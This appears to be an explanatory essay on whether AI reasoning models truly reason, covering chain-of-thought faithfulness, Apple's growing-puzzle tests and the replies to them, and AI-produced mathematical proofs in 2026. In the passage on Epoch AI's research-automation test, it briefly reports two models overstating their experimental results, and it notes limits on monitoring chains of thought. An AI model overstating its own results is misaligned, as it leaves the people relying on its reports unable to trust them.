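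These results fit what Pfau and colleagues said about the limits of dots. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the network can do in one run, the text has to carry the intermediate results, though it need not be good English or mean what it seems to mean. However, Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or open models, because the experiments need the raw chains of thought and often the model's internal states, and the leading companies keep their raw chains private. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish some. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the results apply to the strongest current models.

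### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati thinks reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has absorbed a huge number of worked solutions, and its chain of thought adds text to the context that makes a suitable continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues object to treating the text as evidence of how the model thinks. They accept that generating the text improves accuracy, and they don't object to research into how it helps the model.

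The hypothesis predicts that odd or irrelevant text can sometimes work as well as sensible steps, as it did with the dots and swapped records. It also predicts that gains will be largest in verifiable domains, where training can select solutions that pass a check, and that models will succeed only on problems no longer than those covered in training. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon".

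His group's maze networks did behave this way. One of them solved 68% of mazes whose search records were as long as those in its training data, but only 16% of mazes with records somewhat longer than any it had seen. Random slips at a constant rate would also have lowered accuracy on the longer records, but only to about 50%. These small networks therefore seem to have learned something tied to the lengths they trained on. The results don't show whether large models have the same limit.

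Other evidence is harder to explain as retrieval. The intermediate values in Brauer and colleagues' equations depended on numbers in the question, so the model had to compute them rather than just recall them. Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the idea that an "aha" in a chain marks a sudden realisation. But Boppana and colleagues found that such moments, and changes of approach, occurred almost only in chains where the model's internal prediction of the answer also shifted a lot. This link suggests that words like "aha" are more than an imitation of style, although the researchers couldn't consistently show that the two happened at the same point.

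Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view from Kambhampati. He told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and said that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the company's unit distance proof. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with help from another OpenAI model. Readers can use it to judge whether the argument is valid, but not to check whether the model reached the proof that way.

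A model may have reasoned even if its chain of thought is unfaithful. DeepSeek V3 worked through equations while producing dots, which describe nothing. People's accounts of their own thinking are often unreliable too, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, but we don't conclude from this that people don't reason. A faithful chain can also describe a poor method, as some of the rules for ConceptARC puzzles may have done.

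Mitchell told Quanta that a model's inner process matters more for some uses than for others. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, whatever produced it. When an answer can't be checked that way, she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people would otherwise have little basis for trusting the model on the next problem.

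## What harder tests and new mathematics say about general reasoning

In June 2025, three months after Mitchell's column, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the kind of robustness test she had found missing. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles grow, so someone who understands how to solve a small one should be able to solve a larger one with enough time and care.

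### Apple's growing puzzles

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the solver must first move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, and afterwards must move them all back on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore

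M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which works out at 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks World requires restacking blocks.

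The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. According to Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Claude got less than 80% right with seven disks and almost nothing right with eight.

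Two further results support the idea that the models relied on narrow heuristics. The models did hardly any better when the prompt included the solution method, even though they then only had to follow it. Claude was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web.

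### Four replies

Critics first blamed the failures on the output limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the study's limit of 64,000 isn't reached until 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts this, and argues that the models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40. Stopping early can't explain that error, because it only leaves the list of moves incomplete. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at about eight disks.

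The complaint about River Crossing was right. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The Apple team has since dropped them, and points out that most models already failed with three pairs. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 trips. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences work, so the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

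A third reply was that the models should have had tools. Lawsen asked several of them for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that o4-mini without tools sometimes declared a solvable River Crossing puzzle impossible. With Python, it solved one with 20 pairs after running a simulation that exposed a mistake in its first plan. The Apple team answers that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. If the aim is to get an answer, models should be tested with tools, but Mitchell asks about the steps the models write, which is closer to what Apple measured. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University had similar results, told Quanta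 Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not we call that reasoning.

Finally, the models may have made occasional mistakes. If each move is independently right with probability *p*, all *m* moves are right with probability *p*^m. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. However, a fixed error rate can't explain Claude's results. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so the success rate at eight would be about the square of the rate at seven. A rate of 80% would fall to 64%, and even 50% would fall only to 25%. Claude's success rate fell to almost zero, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

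*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to an accumulation of small random errors. It reports that this explanation fits the results well when models had to write a growing number of the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Since the number of disks never changed, that experiment doesn't show whether extra disks make each move harder.

To find where errors occur, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models got most steps right almost every time, but on a few steps, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time. They usually failed by miscounting a long row of identical checkers, with o4-mini leaving out a red one and GPT-5.2 adding a blue one. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 look several moves ahead and vote among its attempts, it solved puzzles with 16 checkers a side,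 which take 288 moves, in every run. So the model could follow the strategy, and the failures came at least partly from bad copying. They are still failures of robustness, because a longer row of checkers shouldn't matter to someone who knows the method.

### Do newer models still collapse?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

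The closest thing to a rerun of the Apple study uses models older than GPT-5.5. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of them from the Apple study. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model is really reasoning. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, where the number of moves doubles with every disk. A solver who gets 99.9% of moves right would finish 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

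*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a different test of long, exact work, given to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came after GPT-5.5. The test uses a hidden rule made up of a list of terms, each of which can flip a yes-or-no result. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 examples, and must find the next term by canceling the effect of every earlier term on every example. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

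| Earlier terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

With 255 earlier terms, about half of which apply to any one example, the model has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms. Few people could do that in their heads either. The result shows that a model newer than GPT-5.5 can handle a short version of a task and fail at a long one. It doesn't refute Bubeck, who was talking about Apple's puzzles. The models could also write code that did the task, which shows that they had a correct method.

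### Problems nobody had solved

These puzzles have known solutions and are tedious. The mathematics of 2026 is the opposite case, and it gives the strongest argument against the view that reasoning models have only narrow heuristics:

1. The problems were open, so the models had no solution to recall.
2. Solving them took long chains of steps, every one of which had to be valid.
3. Mathematicians or computers checked the proofs, so persuasive but wrong text can't explain the success.

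If all this is right, some AI systems can build long, valid arguments about previously unsolved problems, which a collection of tricks tied to familiar problems could not do.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next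 day with several proof checkers.

The successes are also too widespread to be flukes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI had solved, so it isn't a selection of AI's best results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which might suit a search by trial and error, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

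The models probably recombined known techniques, as mathematicians do. A defender of the heuristics view could raise this as an objection, but Mitchell's first premise includes analogies to past solutions among the things people call reasoning, so the objection mostly concedes that the models reasoned. Much of what mathematicians mean by solving an unsolved problem is choosing techniques that fit it and joining them without a gap.

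### What people, search and proof checkers contributed

A better objection is that the model didn't produce the results alone. Mitchell and Kambhampati both told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models often work inside ordinary software that guides them and checks their output. This matters more for some results than for others.

The unit distance proof is the hardest to explain this way. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model solved the problem in one shot, and Bubeck indicated that it did so without using Lean. People checked the argument afterwards.

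In September, OpenAI used a huge search to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked the proof. How much the result depended on human ideas is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

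Both a human guide and a proof checker were important for the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof checker, Lean, made it possible to trust a proof that no one had read.

Search and checking can make an unreliable reasoner very productive. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one 99% of the time, and a checker will identify it. The mathematical results therefore don't show that the models reason reliably, and Mitchell's fourth premise is about reliability. But a checker can only select a valid proof if the model has written one, so search and checking alone can't account for the proof. The results are strong evidence against the view that the models rely on narrow heuristics, but much weaker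 evidence that their reasoning is robust.

They also leave open whether people can interpret what the models do, which is the other half of the column's conclusion. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and held back a 250,000-page draft in English that he considered "slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. Insight is a reasonable thing to want from mathematics, but the steps are valid with or without it. The gap may also be closing, since a version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it.

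### Tasks without a proof checker

In her column, Mitchell was most doubtful about problems without clear answers or clearly defined steps. Three recent tests come close to that description, some more than others.

Forecasting has no set method, but every question eventually gets an answer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, when the column appeared, the gap had been 20 points. This is good evidence that AI's gains extend beyond mathematics and code. However, forecasting meets only half of Mitchell's description, because past questions with known outcomes can be used for training.

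Inventing a training method for AI models also has no defined steps, but experiments can measure how well one works. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to match a recent human invention they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. This is only one task, but it suggests that a measurable result isn't enough to make a problem easy for AI. One likely reason is that each experiment takes time and money, so a model can't try thousands of ideas as it can with a proof checker.

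Judging research proposals fits the column best, because it has no procedure or final answer, only expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the below-chance score may be noise. Still, the newer models showed no sign of the improvement they made elsewhere.

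The column's distinction still partly holds in late 2026, though forecasting shows that it is not a firm boundary. These tests don't show whether the models do badly because they lack a general ability or because they have had less useful training for such tasks.

### Mitchell's view in 2026, and the replies to her

The column has drawn few direct replies. Apple and its critics were arguing with one another, and the dispute over AI mathematics is wider still. People sometimes set two views against Mitchell's, but both predate the column and come from Sigal Samuel's February 2025 Vox article, *Is AI really thinking and reasoning — or just pretending to?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that the models do reason, but generalise less well than people and rely more on memory. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared them to a very diligent student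 who has memorised hundreds of equations and needs only a little reasoning to combine them. Both views are compatible with the column, which left open how general the models' reasoning was.

In March 2026, Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes something like a model of the world, along with analogy. She remained sceptical of large language models, saying she didn't think they had that capacity yet. She also said that humans are less general than we suppose, and owe much of their generality to living among other people. The unit distance proof, which came two months later, is hard to reconcile with her remark about novelty, at least in mathematics.

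By August, Mitchell was emphasizing measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast that also covers AI's mathematical breakthroughs, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack good ways to measure how it thinks. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. As one warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. The interview predates the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so it doesn't include her view of them.

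In July she had compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold works through statistical associations that nobody understands, and that scientists use it anyway. Bubeck similarly thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do, but Mitchell still wants them to reach the right answers for the right reasons.

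The comparison with AlphaFold fits a reasoning model's forecasts and judgements of research proposals better than it fits its proofs. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without giving an argument for it, so scientists have to test the prediction against experiments or rely on AlphaFold's record, whereas a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion. Forecasts and judgements of proposals also have to be tested or taken on the model's record, but a proposal may never get a test that settles whether the model was right.
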